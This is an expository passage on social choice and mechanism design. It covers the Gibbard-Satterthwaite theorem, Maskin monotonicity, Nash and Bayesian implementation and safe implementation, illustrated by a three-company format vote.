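The proof also shows why strategy-proof rules use so little of what agents report. If the outcome depended on agent 1's second choice, agent 1 would have a reason to lie about it. Weymark describes the need to ignore most preference information as one of the main lessons of research on strategy-proofness. On many restricted domains where dictatorship isn't inevitable, a strategy-proof rule can still depend only on each agent's favourite.

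### More than two agents

With three agents, the proof begins by making two of them submit the same ranking. Demuynck gives the full argument, which comes from a 2001 paper by Arunava Sen. Let f be a strategy-proof function for three agents that can produce at least three outcomes. Define a two-agent function g by treating agents 1 and 2 as a pair:

g(P₁, P₃) = f(P₁, P₁, P₃).

The function g can still produce every outcome, because f picks any outcome that all three agents put first. It is also strategy-proof. Agent 3 can't gain by lying under g, since it can't gain under f. If both members of the pair have the true ranking P but report the same false ranking, we can treat the change as two steps, with agent 1 switching first and agent 2 second. Neither step can produce an outcome that P ranks higher than the one before it, because each is a misreport under f by a single agent with true ranking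 P. The pair therefore can't gain by lying either. The two-agent theorem applies to g, so its dictator is either agent 3 or the pair.

If agent 3 is the dictator of g, then f chooses agent 3's favourite outcome, a, whenever agents 1 and 2 report the same ranking. Suppose f chose another outcome, b, when they reported different rankings, P₁ and P₂. When both report P₁, the outcome is a, and agent 2 could change it to b by reporting P₂. If agent 2's true ranking is P₁, strategy-proofness requires P₁ to rank a above b. When agent 1 reports P₁ and agent 2 reports P₂, the outcome is b, and agent 1 could change it to a by reporting P₂. If agent 1's true ranking is P₁, strategy-proofness requires P₁ to rank b above a. These requirements contradict each other, so agent 3 must also be the dictator of f.

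If the pair is the dictator of g, then fixing agent 3's report leaves a function of the separate reports of agents 1 and 2. This function is strategy-proof, and it can produce every outcome because agents 1 and 2 get their favourite whenever they agree. One of them is therefore its dictator. It remains to show that this is the same agent whatever agent 3 reports.

Suppose that agent 1 were the dictator when agent 3 reported P₃, and agent 2 were the dictator when agent 3 reported a different ranking Q₃. Two different strict rankings order at least one pair of outcomes differently, so let a and b be outcomes such that P₃ ranks a above b and Q₃ ranks b above a. Now let agent 1's favourite be b and agent 2's favourite be a. If agent 3's true ranking is P₃, it gets b by being honest and a by reporting Q₃, so it gains by lying. A strategy-proof rule must therefore have the same dictator for every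 report agent 3 can make. Repeating the argument one agent at a time extends the theorem to any number of agents.

### From social choice functions to game forms

In a game form, agents choose strategies, and these may look nothing like rankings. Gibbard's idea was to use dominant strategies to translate one into the other. Let g now be a game form with at least three attainable outcomes in which every agent has a dominant strategy for every ranking. For each agent i and ranking P, pick one such strategy and call it σᵢ(P). Then define the social choice function

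v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)).

This function takes the agents' rankings and returns the outcome that results when each agent plays the dominant strategy for its reported ranking. It is strategy-proof because a false report can at most replace an agent's dominant strategy with a different one, which can't give that agent a better outcome.

To apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, we also need to know that v can produce every outcome that g can. Suppose some combination of strategies produces an outcome x under g. If we replace agent 1's strategy with its dominant strategy for a ranking that puts x first, the outcome is still x, because under that ranking the dominant strategy must do at least as well as the strategy it replaced, and every other outcome ranks lower. We can do the same for each of the other agents in turn. Every agent is then playing a dominant strategy for a ranking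 that puts x first, and the outcome is still x, so v can produce x too.

By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, v has a dictator, agent k. Gibbard still had to show that agent k can force any attainable outcome in the original game form, even when the others play strategies that v never uses. Suppose agent k plays its dominant strategy for a ranking that puts x first, but the others' strategies make the outcome y instead. If we replace their strategies, one agent at a time, with dominant strategies for rankings that put y first, the outcome stays y at each step, as before. Every agent is then playing a strategy that v uses, and agent k's ranking puts x first, so the outcome must be x because agent k is the dictator of v. This contradiction shows that agent k can force x, and the same argument works for every attainable outcome.

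The theorem covers all game forms, so even if the agents in the format vote announce their favourites before voting, at least one of them has a ranking for which no plan is dominant. The theorem also explains why Alice had no dominant strategy in one of the two states of Maskin's energy example. Those rules have four outcomes and no dictator, so Alice or Bob had to lack a dominant strategy for some ranking.

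The last part of Gibbard's argument depends on dominance and can fail for an ex post equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 names a format and the protocol adopts it unless both of the others object, in which case x wins. The designer tells agent 1 to name its company's favourite and tells the others never to object. Agent 1 then gets its favourite, and a single objection has no effect, so no agent gains by deviating alone, whatever the companies' rankings. These strategies are therefore an ex post equilibrium. The game form has no dictator, because agents 2 and 3 can together prevent agent 1 from getting y. But never objecting isn't a dominant strategy, because if agent 1 names y and agent 3 objects, an agent 2 that likes x best does better by objecting too.

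Even so, agent 1 gets its favourite whenever the agents all follow their instructions, so the social choice function is dictatorial although the game form isn't. In an ex post equilibrium, an agent can't gain by playing the strategy intended for a different ranking, so the resulting social choice function is strategy-proof. On the full preference domain, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the function has a dictator if it can produce at least three outcomes. A designer who settles for ex post equilibrium can let the other agents block agent 1, but only if they never do so when everyone complies.

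### What does not follow from the theorem

The theorem guarantees only that a function without a dictator has at least one combination of rankings at which some agent could gain by lying. It doesn't imply that there are many such combinations. In the format vote, an agent can manipulate only if the three companies have three different favourites and at least one company ranks x last, which happens in 36 of the 216 combinations (one in six). For rules that treat all outcomes alike, *The Geometry of Manipulation* gives a lower bound on the share of combinations that can be manipulated, but with four outcomes the bound is less than one in 10²². *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows, however, that the share is not negligible for rules far from both dictatorship and a choice between only two outcomes.

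An opportunity to manipulate may also be hard to recognise. Agent 3 gains by voting for y only if the other two vote x and y. If they vote x and z, voting for y would stop its favourite from winning, so it needs good information about their votes, or luck. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons voters may not manipulate even when they could.

Manipulation also doesn't have to make the outcome worse for the group. When agent 3 switches its vote from z to y, the outcome changes from a format that two of the three companies rank last to one that none of them ranks last. Agent 1 loses its favourite but gets its second choice. The designer may well prefer this result, even though agent 3 ignored its instructions. But the designer can no longer treat the votes as evidence of what the companies want.

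Manipulation can also fail when more than one agent tries it. With the rankings in the table, agent 2 can also gain by voting for z instead of y. But if agents 2 and 3 both switch, the votes are x, z and y, which is another three-way tie, so x still wins. *Gibbard–Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules* (Grandi, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in an election with four voters and five candidates. Two voters rank the honest winner last, and either could replace it by voting for the other's favourite, but if both do, the changes cancel out. Another voter, who has nothing to gain by manipulating, can stop either of them by moving its vote to the current winner.

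Interference like this can make manipulation risky, but a voter can sometimes avoid part of that risk. Slinko and White (2008) strengthen the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* They prove that, under any rule without a dictator that can produce at least three outcomes, a voter will sometimes have a strategic vote that can help them and can't backfire, however other voters with similar rankings vote. This guarantee doesn't cover interference from voters with different rankings, which agents 2 and 3 face.

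Agents 2 and 3 would each like the other to compromise. If agent 3 compromises, agent 2's favourite, y, wins, and if agent 2 compromises, agent 3's favourite, z, wins. In either case, no agent can then gain by changing its vote alone. The format vote therefore has at least two Nash equilibria for these rankings, and Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out either of them.

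## Nash equilibrium: what a protocol without a dictator can achieve

Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement than dominance, because each agent only needs a reason to follow its instructions when the others follow theirs. If there are at least three agents and they all know one another's preferences, a designer can make any social choice function the result of a safe equilibrium, without a dictator. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) describes the method, in which every agent reports everybody's preferences and the protocol ignores a single dissenter.

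### A rule that ignores one dissenter

Suppose the designer of the format vote wants to adopt the winner of a Borda count. A format gets two points from each company that ranks it first and one from each company that ranks it second, and alphabetical order breaks ties. If each agent reported only its own company's ranking, some agents would gain by lying. Maskin and Sjostrom recount that Borda knew this and meant his method only for "honest men".

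The designer can instead ask each agent for the rankings of all three companies. If at least two reports match, the protocol computes the Borda winner from the matching report. If all three differ, it adopts x. With n agents, the protocol would follow any report that at least n − 1 of them submit.

In the intended profile, every agent tells the truth. If two agents do so, their reports match, and the third cannot change the format. No agent gains by deviating alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument holds if the designer replaces the Borda count with any other social choice function. If that function can produce at least two formats, the game form has no dictator, because two agents that agree can always overrule the third.

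This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because telling the truth isn't a dominant strategy. If agents 1 and 2 submit different reports, agent 3 can decide between them, and it may prefer the format that results from the false report.

A lone deviator can't hurt the agents that comply, and the designer still gets the format it wanted. But two deviators can obtain any format the function can produce by submitting the same false report. An agent also loses nothing by lying alone, so even a tiny outside payment would make lying worthwhile.

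The method needs a third agent. With only two, the protocol can't tell which of two conflicting reports to ignore.

### Equilibria the designer does not want

Under the rule, it is an equilibrium for all three agents to submit the same one of the 216 possible reports, whether or not it is true. If every company ranks x last, the agents can still all claim that everyone ranks it first, and no agent can correct this by being the only one to tell the truth. The original format vote has the same defect, since three votes for x are an equilibrium even when x is everyone's last choice.

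Agents may not tell the truth even when the truth is an equilibrium. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, note that theorists commonly assume they will. The assumption seems reasonable when the alternative is a lie that hurts everyone, but less so when a lie suits some of the agents. Suppose the companies have the rankings from the table in the previous section: x > y > z, y > z > x and z > y > x. The Borda winner is y, with four points, but agent 3 prefers z. It could announce that it will submit a false report under which z wins. If agents 1 and 2 each expect the other to go along, neither can gain by refusing.

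A designer who doesn't want to rely on which equilibrium the agents choose can ask for full implementation. As defined in Maskin (1999), *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, this requires that every outcome the designer wants can result from a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium gives an outcome the designer wants. The paper had circulated since 1977, and most later work on full implementation builds on it.

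### Maskin monotonicity

The designer may be content with any of several outcomes, so let F(P) be the set of outcomes it wants when the agents' rankings are P. Maskin found a condition that F must satisfy before any protocol can fully implement it. Suppose the designer wants outcome a at P, and the rankings then change to P′. If a has not fallen relative to any other outcome in any agent's ranking, the designer must still want a. In symbols, write a ≥ᵢ b when agent i likes a at least as much as b. Then F is monotonic if

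a ∈ F(P), and a ≥ᵢ b at P implies a ≥ᵢ b at P′ for every agent i and outcome b, together imply a ∈ F(P′).

This is necessary because full implementation requires an equilibrium at P that produces a. In that equilibrium, no agent can reach an outcome it likes better than a by deviating alone. After the change to P′, each agent can still reach only the same outcomes by deviating, and none of those outcomes has risen above a in that agent's ranking. The same strategies are therefore an equilibrium at P′ and still produce a. If the designer doesn't want a at P′, the protocol has an unwanted equilibrium.

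The social choice function behind the format vote fails this test. When agents 1, 2 and 3 have the rankings x > y > z, y > z > x and z > y > x, their honest votes all differ and the designer wants x. If agent 3's ranking changes to y > z > x, format x is still last in that ranking, so it hasn't fallen. But y now has two first places, so the designer wants y.

No protocol, however elaborate, can cope with this change. At the original rankings, the protocol must have an equilibrium that produces x. Agent 3 ranks x last, so all its deviations from that equilibrium must also lead to x, or it would gain by deviating. Swapping y and z in agent 3's ranking therefore gives it no reason to deviate, and x remains an equilibrium outcome. Maskin and Sjostrom report that the Borda count and the Copeland rule, which compares the options in pairs, also fail. With three or more options, settling for only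 some of the tied winners doesn't help the designer.

By contrast, the authority's goal in Maskin's energy example is monotonic. The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Moving from state 1 to state 2, oil drops from second to last in Alice's ranking, and moving from state 2 to state 1, gas drops from second to last in Bob's. In both cases, the fuel the authority stops wanting has fallen in someone's ranking.

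### How a dissenter can break a false consensus

Monotonicity is almost sufficient as well. Maskin proves that with at least three agents, a protocol can fully implement any monotonic F that also has "no veto power", which means that the designer wants any outcome that all the agents, or all but one, rank first. In the version that Maskin and Sjostrom present, each agent submits an outcome, a full set of rankings and a whole number from 1 to n. The protocol then applies three rules:

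1. If all the agents submit the same outcome and rankings, and the designer wants that outcome at those rankings, the protocol adopts it.
2. If exactly one agent dissents, the protocol looks at the ranking that the others attribute to the dissenter. It adopts the dissenter's proposal if that ranking puts it no higher than the outcome the others agree on. Otherwise, their outcome stands.
3. In every other case, the sum of the numbers selects one agent, and the protocol adopts that agent's proposal.

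Suppose all three format agents falsely claim that every company has the ranking x > y > z, when in fact every company ranks y first and x last. An agent can now dissent and propose y. The protocol grants the request because the others have reported that this agent prefers x to y. The agent gains by dissenting, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium. When the reports are true, the same rule allows a dissenter only outcomes that it likes no better than the agreed one, so it has no reason to dissent.

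Monotonicity guarantees that such a dissenter exists whenever the agents agree on an outcome the designer doesn't want. That outcome must have fallen relative to some other outcome in somebody's ranking, and that agent can propose the other outcome. If the agents disagree, at least n − 1 of them can each trigger the third rule and choose a winning number. In equilibrium, those agents must therefore already be getting their favourite outcome, and the no-veto-power condition ensures that the designer wants it.

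*Nash implementation without no-veto power* (Benoît and Ok, 2008) shows that monotonicity alone is enough for Nash implementation with three or more agents if the protocol can use random draws or awards, neither of which occurs in equilibrium. Some rules that violate the no-veto-power condition don't need draws or awards. For example, the designer may want any format that every company likes at least as much as x, the format already in use. This rule violates the condition because one company can block a format that the other two rank first, but Maskin and Sjostrom show that an ordinary protocol can still fully implement it.

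Maskin's construction gives up the simpler rule's guarantee that a dissenter changes nothing. If an agent that already has its favourite format malfunctions or doesn't mind the loss, it can make any other format win. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, object to this feature in protocols for trading goods, because the slightest deviation by one trader can lead to a very bad outcome, and a trader who follows the equilibrium may lose everything it brought to the market. They also doubt that agents could know everyone's preferences in such detail, and note that the messages grow with the number of agents. Gavan and Penta strengthen monotonicity for designers who can't accept every outcome that a dissenter might cause.

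### One desired outcome brings the dictator back

The Muller-Satterthwaite theorem (1977) applies when the designer wants exactly one outcome for each combination of rankings. In that case, if at least three outcomes are attainable and the preference domain is full, monotonicity implies dictatorship.

To prove it, we show that a monotonic social choice function f is strategy-proof and then apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose f were not strategy-proof. Then some agent prefers b to a, but gets a by reporting its true ranking and b by reporting a false one. Consider a third ranking for this agent that puts b first and a second, and keep everyone else's ranking fixed.

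Moving from the false ranking, where the outcome is b, to the third ranking puts b at the top or keeps it there, so monotonicity requires the outcome to remain b. Moving from the true ranking, where the outcome is a, to the third ranking doesn't lower a relative to any alternative, because only b is above a in the third ranking and b was already above a in the true one. So the outcome must also remain a. But f can't give both a and b for the same rankings, so no such agent exists.

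The full domain matters here because the third ranking has to be possible. Dasgupta and colleagues call a domain "rich" if it has enough such intermediate rankings, and they prove that monotonicity also implies strategy-proofness on every rich domain. On these domains, a designer who requires a single outcome and full implementation gains nothing by replacing dominant strategies with Nash equilibrium.

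If rankings can include ties, even a dictatorship fails monotonicity. Suppose f gives x for one combination of rankings and y for another. At a combination where every agent ranks x and y joint first, neither has fallen in any agent's ranking, so monotonicity requires f to give both. Maskin and Sjostrom conclude that, when all rankings with ties are possible, the only monotonic functions that give a single outcome for each combination are those that always give the same outcome.

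### Allowing more than one outcome

A designer can avoid dictatorship by accepting several outcomes for some rankings. When rankings are strict, an outcome is Pareto optimal if there is no other outcome that every agent prefers. The Pareto rule, under which the designer accepts every Pareto optimal outcome, is monotonic, because a Pareto optimal outcome stays Pareto optimal as long as no agent moves another outcome above it. The rule also satisfies no veto power, because an outcome that even one agent ranks first is Pareto optimal. With three or more agents, Maskin's protocol therefore fully implements the rule.

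But the Pareto rule often narrows the choice very little. In the format vote, all three formats are Pareto optimal in 102 of the 216 combinations of rankings, and two are in another 90. The rule singles out one format only in the remaining 24, where all three companies have the same favourite anyway. If the designer narrows the rule so that it picks a single format for each combination, and keeps it monotonic, it becomes a dictatorship by the Muller-Satterthwaite theorem.

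Maskin and Sjostrom describe a rule for three agents that avoids dictatorship with hardly any ambiguity. Applied to the formats, the rule selects whichever of x and y a majority prefers, and also selects z if all three companies rank it first. A protocol without a dictator can fully implement this rule, which selects a single format in 208 of the 216 combinations of rankings. In the other eight, all three companies rank z first, but the protocol also has a bad equilibrium that produces x or y.

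### Equilibria that are always Pareto optimal

Schmeidler and Hurwicz (1978), in *Construction of Outcome Functions Guaranteeing Existence and Pareto Optimality of Nash Equilibria*, asked whether a game form without a dictator can have a Nash equilibrium for every combination of preferences and have only Pareto optimal equilibrium outcomes. For more than two agents, they showed that it can if all rankings are strict, or if ties are possible but the designer requires only weak Pareto optimality, which rules out an outcome only when every agent strictly prefers another. For two agents, they showed that no game form without a dictator meets both conditions.

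The "kingmaker" protocol is a simple example for three agents. Agent 1 chooses agent 2 or agent 3 as king, and agents 2 and 3 each name a format. All three choose at the same time, and the format the king named wins. If agents 2 and 3 name their favourites and agent 1 picks whichever of them named the format it prefers, no agent gains by deviating alone. In any equilibrium the king gets its favourite format, so the outcome is Pareto optimal when rankings are strict. No agent can force or rule out a format on its own.

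Suppose the rankings are again x > y > z, y > z > x and z > y > x. In one equilibrium, agent 1 chooses agent 2 as king and gets y. In another, agent 1 chooses agent 3 and both potential kings name z. Agent 2 has no reason to name y instead, because it isn't king, and agent 1 has no reason to switch kings, because it would get z either way. The equilibrium outcomes are always the favourites of agents 2 and 3, and when these differ, the designer can't be sure which will result.

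Naming its favourite is never worse for agent 2 than naming z, and it is better if agent 1 makes agent 2 king, so naming z is a dominated strategy. If agents avoid dominated strategies, agents 2 and 3 both name their favourites and the outcome is whichever of the two agent 1 prefers. The protocol then produces a single outcome for every combination of rankings, all three formats are attainable and there is still no dictator. The Muller-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because the other Nash equilibria still exist and the designer is relying on the agents not to play them.

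Maskin and Sjostrom report that, on this assumption, a designer can implement "almost anything". Designers can also make the agents move in turns, or accept a small probability of the wrong outcome. But such protocols require stronger assumptions about how agents behave. Maskin and Sjostrom cite work by Cabrales and Ponti showing that when a protocol relies on agents to eliminate dominated strategies, agents that adapt gradually can settle on the wrong equilibrium.

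Ties show why Schmeidler and Hurwicz needed their conditions. If the king likes y and z equally, it may name z even though both other agents prefer y. No protocol can always avoid this problem. Suppose x is an equilibrium outcome and some agent prefers format y. If all the other agents become indifferent between x and y, and their rankings otherwise stay the same, x hasn't fallen in any agent's ranking, so it is still an equilibrium outcome. But switching to y would help one agent and hurt nobody.

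### Why two agents are not enough

Maskin and Sjostrom outline the proof for two agents. It begins by showing that, for any outcome a, at least one agent must be able to reach a whatever the other plays. Otherwise, each agent would have a strategy that prevented the other from reaching a. If both played those strategies, the result would be some other outcome b, and neither could change it to a alone. If both agents ranked a first and b second, those strategies would be an equilibrium, even though both agents would prefer a.

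The same agent must be able to reach every outcome. Otherwise, agent 1 might always be able to reach a while agent 2 could always reach b. If agent 1 then ranked a first and agent 2 ranked b first, one of them would always want to deviate, so there would be no equilibrium.

Let agent 1 be the agent that can reach every outcome. It can also force any outcome a without knowing what agent 2 will do. To see this, let agent 1 rank a first and agent 2 rank it last. An equilibrium exists, and its outcome must be a because agent 1 can always reach a. Agent 2 would prefer any other outcome, so none of its strategies can lead to one while agent 1 plays its equilibrium strategy. That strategy therefore forces a. Since this holds for every outcome, agent 1 is a dictator.

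Unlike Gibbard's theorem, this result applies even when there are only two outcomes. Under the previous section's rule, y wins only if both agents vote for it. This rule is strategy-proof and has no dictator. But if both agents prefer y and both vote for x, neither can change the outcome alone, so their votes form a Nash equilibrium whose outcome isn't Pareto optimal.

Adding a third agent helps only if the protocol distributes power in the right way. *Acceptable representations* (Peleg and Peters, 2010) characterises the possible distributions for three or more agents. One condition is that two groups with no member in common must not both have the power to veto the same outcome. If they did, both might veto a format that everyone ranks first, and no single agent could undo both vetoes. The rule that keeps x unless all three companies vote for the same replacement fails for this reason,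 since all three may prefer y and still vote for x.

Even when all of a protocol's equilibria are Pareto optimal, a group of agents may gain by deviating together. Dutta (1984), in *Effectivity Functions and Acceptable Game Forms*, proves that no game form with the two properties that Schmeidler and Hurwicz wanted always has a strong Nash equilibrium, one in which no group has a joint deviation that benefits all its members. In the kingmaker protocol, for example, suppose the three agents rank the formats x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y. Whichever format wins, two agents both prefer another one, and any two agents can force any format.

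### When agents do not know one another's preferences

Everything so far assumes that the agents know one another's rankings. Under the rule that ignores one dissenter, the agents have to report those rankings, and agent 1 needs to know the favourites of agents 2 and 3 to choose a king. If the agents know only their own rankings, having a Nash equilibrium for each combination of rankings may be useless, because an agent can't tell which equilibrium strategy to play.

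An ex post equilibrium avoids this difficulty because each agent's strategy depends only on its own ranking. But the resulting social choice function is then strategy-proof, since no agent can gain by playing the strategy meant for a different ranking. If the function is defined on the full domain and can produce three or more outcomes, it therefore has a dictator.

When agents know one another's preferences, a designer can create a protocol that has a good equilibrium and no dictator, but removing the bad equilibria is difficult. If each agent's strategy can depend only on its own preferences, any social choice function that a protocol achieves in even one ex post equilibrium is dictatorial, so this argument doesn't depend on removing bad equilibria.

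Bayesian equilibrium is less demanding. Each agent assigns probabilities to the others' preferences and plays the strategy with the highest expected utility, given how the others' strategies depend on their preferences. In some cases another choice would have been better for the agent, but no other strategy does better on average.

In the format vote, suppose each agent thinks that the other two companies' rankings are independent and that all six rankings are equally likely for each. If the others vote honestly, an agent's vote leads to these probabilities:

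| Agent votes for | x wins | y wins | z wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| y | 3/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| z | 3/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 |

Suppose an agent has the ranking z > y > x. Voting for y instead of z shifts a probability of 4/9 from z to y without making x less likely. Voting for x is even worse for the agent. The same reasoning works for every other ranking, so honest voting is a Bayesian equilibrium of a protocol with three outcomes and no dictator.

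The result depends on what the agents believe. Suppose the agent that ranks z first thinks that each of the others will vote for x with probability 0.45, for y with probability 0.45 and for z with probability 0.1. Let z be worth 1 to it, y 0.5 and x 0. Its vote matters only if the other two disagree. Those cases contribute 0.18 to its expected utility if it votes for z and 0.2475 if it votes for y, so it should vote for y.

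Bayesian protocols can also have unwanted equilibria, such as everyone voting for x in the format vote. For full implementation, a designer must make honesty worthwhile on average and also needs a Bayesian version of monotonicity, which Maskin and Sjostrom describe.

The designer also has to know enough about the agents' beliefs to check that honesty is each agent's best strategy. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the designer might create shared beliefs by publishing how often each kind of preference has occurred in the past. But they prove that truth-telling is a Bayesian equilibrium for all possible beliefs only if it is a dominant strategy. If an agent would gain by lying for even one combination of the others' preferences, it will lie when it is certain that the others have those preferences. A designer who wants agents to be honest whatever they believe must therefore make honesty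 a dominant strategy, which requires a dictator when there are three or more outcomes on the full domain.

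## Requiring acceptable outcomes after a deviation

Protocols that rely on Nash equilibrium often use the threat of bad outcomes to deter deviations, but those outcomes occur if an agent deviates by mistake, out of malice or for a reason the designer overlooked. Gavan and Penta therefore ask what a protocol can achieve if the outcome of a deviation must also be acceptable to the designer. On a full preference domain, it can achieve very little, with or without a dictator. On some narrower domains, the designer can meet this requirement while giving up almost nothing.

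### The acceptable set and the number of deviators

As in Maskin's theory, the agents know the state of the world, which fixes everyone's preferences, and the designer doesn't. For each state θ, the designer names a set F(θ) of outcomes it wants and a larger or equal set A(θ) of outcomes it can accept. It also chooses a number k of deviators to guard against. A protocol safely implements F if it meets two conditions in every state θ:

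1. The outcomes of its Nash equilibria are exactly the outcomes in F(θ).
2. If at most k agents deviate from any of these equilibria, the outcome is in A(θ).

The first condition is full implementation. The second is new and covers every deviation, including those that hurt the deviator, so the designer needs no theory of why agents deviate. But it doesn't stop a group from gaining by deviating together, because the group may prefer another acceptable outcome to the intended one. Gavan and Penta suggest that a designer worried about group deviations could accept only outcomes that no two agents both prefer to the intended one.

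A designer might choose the acceptable set A(θ) so that every agent avoids its worst outcome, or so that the outcome stays close to the target. A(θ) might instead be the set of outcomes that are physically possible in state θ, or the set of punishments the designer would actually carry out. In each case, the designer needs punishments to make the agents reveal the state, but the state determines which punishments the designer can use.

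### A punishment that is only sometimes acceptable

Gavan and Penta illustrate the problem with three firms, each a monopolist in its own country. Firms 1 and 2 could operate in any of the three countries, while firm 3 is deep in debt and can operate only at home. A competition authority has three options:

- a: keep the status quo.
- b: open the markets, so that firms share every market they can enter.
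- c: let firm 3 go bankrupt, with firms 1 and 2 splitting its market and its debt.

Demand in firm 3's market can be low, medium or high, and only the firms know which. The authority wants a when demand is low and b otherwise. When demand is low, all three firms rank a first. When it is high, they all still prefer a to b, but firm 1 or firm 2 prefers c to a, because firm 3's market is then worth its debt.

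To get what it wants, the authority needs a protocol with an equilibrium that produces *a* when demand is low. But the firms could play the same strategies when demand is high, colluding to keep their monopolies. The collusion breaks down only if some firm gains by deviating. No firm would deviate to get *b*, so the protocol has to let one of them bring about *c*.

The same deviation is then possible when demand is low. No firm would gain from it, but a firm that made it by mistake would bankrupt firm 3. Suppose the authority can't accept c when demand is low or medium, because most firms then rank it last. It might lack the political support to let firm 3 fail, for example. The protocol then can't let a firm deviate from the low-demand equilibrium to c, so nothing stops the firms from colluding when demand is high. The authority therefore has to accept the same outcome when demand is high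 as when it is low. It can safely get b when demand is medium and a otherwise, but this gives up competition when demand is high, even though the authority would accept c there.

### If only the target is acceptable

The strictest designer accepts only the target. Gavan and Penta prove that if a social choice function f has even one state in which only its target is acceptable, f must be constant, with the same target in every state.

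To see why, suppose x is the target in state θ and the only acceptable outcome there. Take an equilibrium for θ. Its outcome is x, and the outcome must still be x after any one agent deviates. So no agent can gain by deviating, whatever its preferences, and the same strategies are an equilibrium in every state. Full implementation requires every equilibrium in a state to produce that state's target, so x must be the target in every state.

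The proof relies on the requirement that every equilibrium be good. Without it, perfect safety is easy to achieve. The previous section's rule that ignores one dissenter still produces the intended format after any single deviation. With n agents, a protocol that follows the report submitted by more than half of them withstands any number of deviators below n/2. Like the original rule, it works for any social choice function, but it also has equilibria in which everyone tells the same lie. A designer can therefore have perfect safety by relying on the agents to play the truthful equilibrium, but not while also eliminating the false equilibria.

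A designer who wants more than one outcome in some states can sometimes have a safe equilibrium without a dictator. Gavan and Penta give an example with four agents and two states, in which the designer wants any outcome that at least half the agents rank first and accepts only those outcomes after a deviation.

| | State L | State R |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | a > b > c | c > b > a |
| Agents 3 and 4 | b > c > a | a > c > b |
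| Wanted and acceptable | a, b | a, c |

The protocol can let a single deviator exchange one wanted outcome for the other and still be safe. For instance, in an equilibrium that produces b in state L, agent 3 might be able to change the outcome to a. It has no reason to, because it prefers b, and the designer would be equally happy with a. In state R, agent 3 prefers a and would make the change, so those strategies are no longer an equilibrium.

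### If nobody may get their worst outcome

A weaker requirement is that no agent gets its worst outcome, even after a deviation. Gavan and Penta show that no social choice function can guarantee this if the preference domain is full and there are no more outcomes than agents.

Suppose the three companies in the format vote have these rankings:

| Company | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x > y > z |
| 2 | y > z > x |
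| 3 | z > x > y |

Company 1 rules out z, company 2 rules out x and company 3 rules out y, so the acceptable set is empty. This happens in 48 of the 216 combinations of rankings (two in nine). In these cases, some company would get its worst format even if the designer knew the rankings, chose the format itself and no agent could deviate, so the result does not depend on strategic behaviour.

With four formats, at least one would be nobody's worst, so this argument would fail. The guarantee is still impossible under Nash equilibrium, but for a reason that involves strategy.

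### If every outcome is sometimes the target

Suppose again that the domain is full, and that f is surjective, meaning every outcome is the target in some state. Gavan and Penta prove that f can then be safe under Nash equilibrium only if every outcome is acceptable in every state.

Suppose it did exclude something, so that y is unacceptable in some state θ, where the target is x. Because the domain is full, there is another state in which every agent ranks y first and x second. Call it the unanimous state. Two different outcomes must be equilibrium outcomes there:

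- In state θ, some equilibrium produces x, and no single deviation from it can lead to y. In the unanimous state, y is the only outcome that anyone likes better than x, so no agent can gain by deviating. The strategies that produce x are still an equilibrium.
- Since f is surjective, y is the target in some state, and the protocol has an equilibrium that produces it. In the unanimous state, y is everyone's favourite, so those strategies are still an equilibrium too.

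But f has only one target in the unanimous state, so the designer can't have excluded y.

The proof uses surjectivity only to guarantee that y is the target in some state. Without surjectivity, it still shows that any outcome that is the target in one state must be acceptable in every state. On a full domain, every target is somebody's worst outcome in some state, so the guarantee against worst outcomes is impossible however many outcomes there are.

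With at least three outcomes, the Muller-Satterthwaite theorem implies that the functions covered by this result are dictatorial anyway. Gibbard's theorem allows dictatorship, but a dictatorship isn't safe in the sense used here, because a dictator that makes a mistake can bring about any outcome.

*Safe Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Chopra, Gavan and Penta, 2025) shows with a similar argument that accepting every Pareto optimal outcome, which can avoid dictatorship in ordinary Nash implementation, doesn't help here either. Suppose y is unacceptable in state θ, and some equilibrium there produces x. If y then moves to the top of every agent's ranking and nothing else changes, the equilibrium survives, because no single deviation from it leads to y. But y is now the only Pareto optimal outcome, so x is no longer acceptable. The same reasoning applies to any rule that selects only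 y whenever every agent ranks y first.

### Comonotonicity

All these proofs about Nash equilibrium use the same step. An equilibrium survives a change in preferences unless some agent comes to prefer an outcome that it can reach by deviating, and safety limits those outcomes to the acceptable set. Gavan and Penta turn this step into a general condition that they call comonotonicity. Suppose that when the state changes from θ to θ′, the target f(θ) doesn't fall relative to any outcome in A(θ) in any agent's ranking. Comonotonicity then requires that

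f(θ′) = f(θ) and A(θ) ⊆ A(θ′).

Maskin monotonicity also requires the target to stay the same, but only if it hasn't fallen relative to any outcome, acceptable or not. The smaller the acceptable set, the more changes in preferences the designer has to ignore. In the three-firm example, a falls relative only to c when demand goes from low to high, so the authority can't respond to the change if c is unacceptable when demand is low.

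The second requirement follows because the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium in θ′. Any k deviators can bring about the same outcomes in θ′ as in θ, so the designer must be able to accept those outcomes in θ′. The first requirement is always necessary, but the second is necessary only if the designer is asking for as much safety as possible, meaning that no protocol could keep deviations within smaller acceptable sets.

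Comonotonicity is also almost sufficient. With at least three agents and k below n/2, Gavan and Penta show that a designer can safely implement any comonotonic function that also satisfies a "safe no-veto" condition. If all the agents, or all but one, agree on the best outcome within any state's acceptable set, the condition requires that, in the state where they agree, the designer wants that outcome and accepts every outcome. This is demanding, but it has no effect when agents' interests conflict enough to prevent such agreement. Random draws let the designer drop the condition under mild assumptions, though the proof then requires k to be below n/2 − 1.

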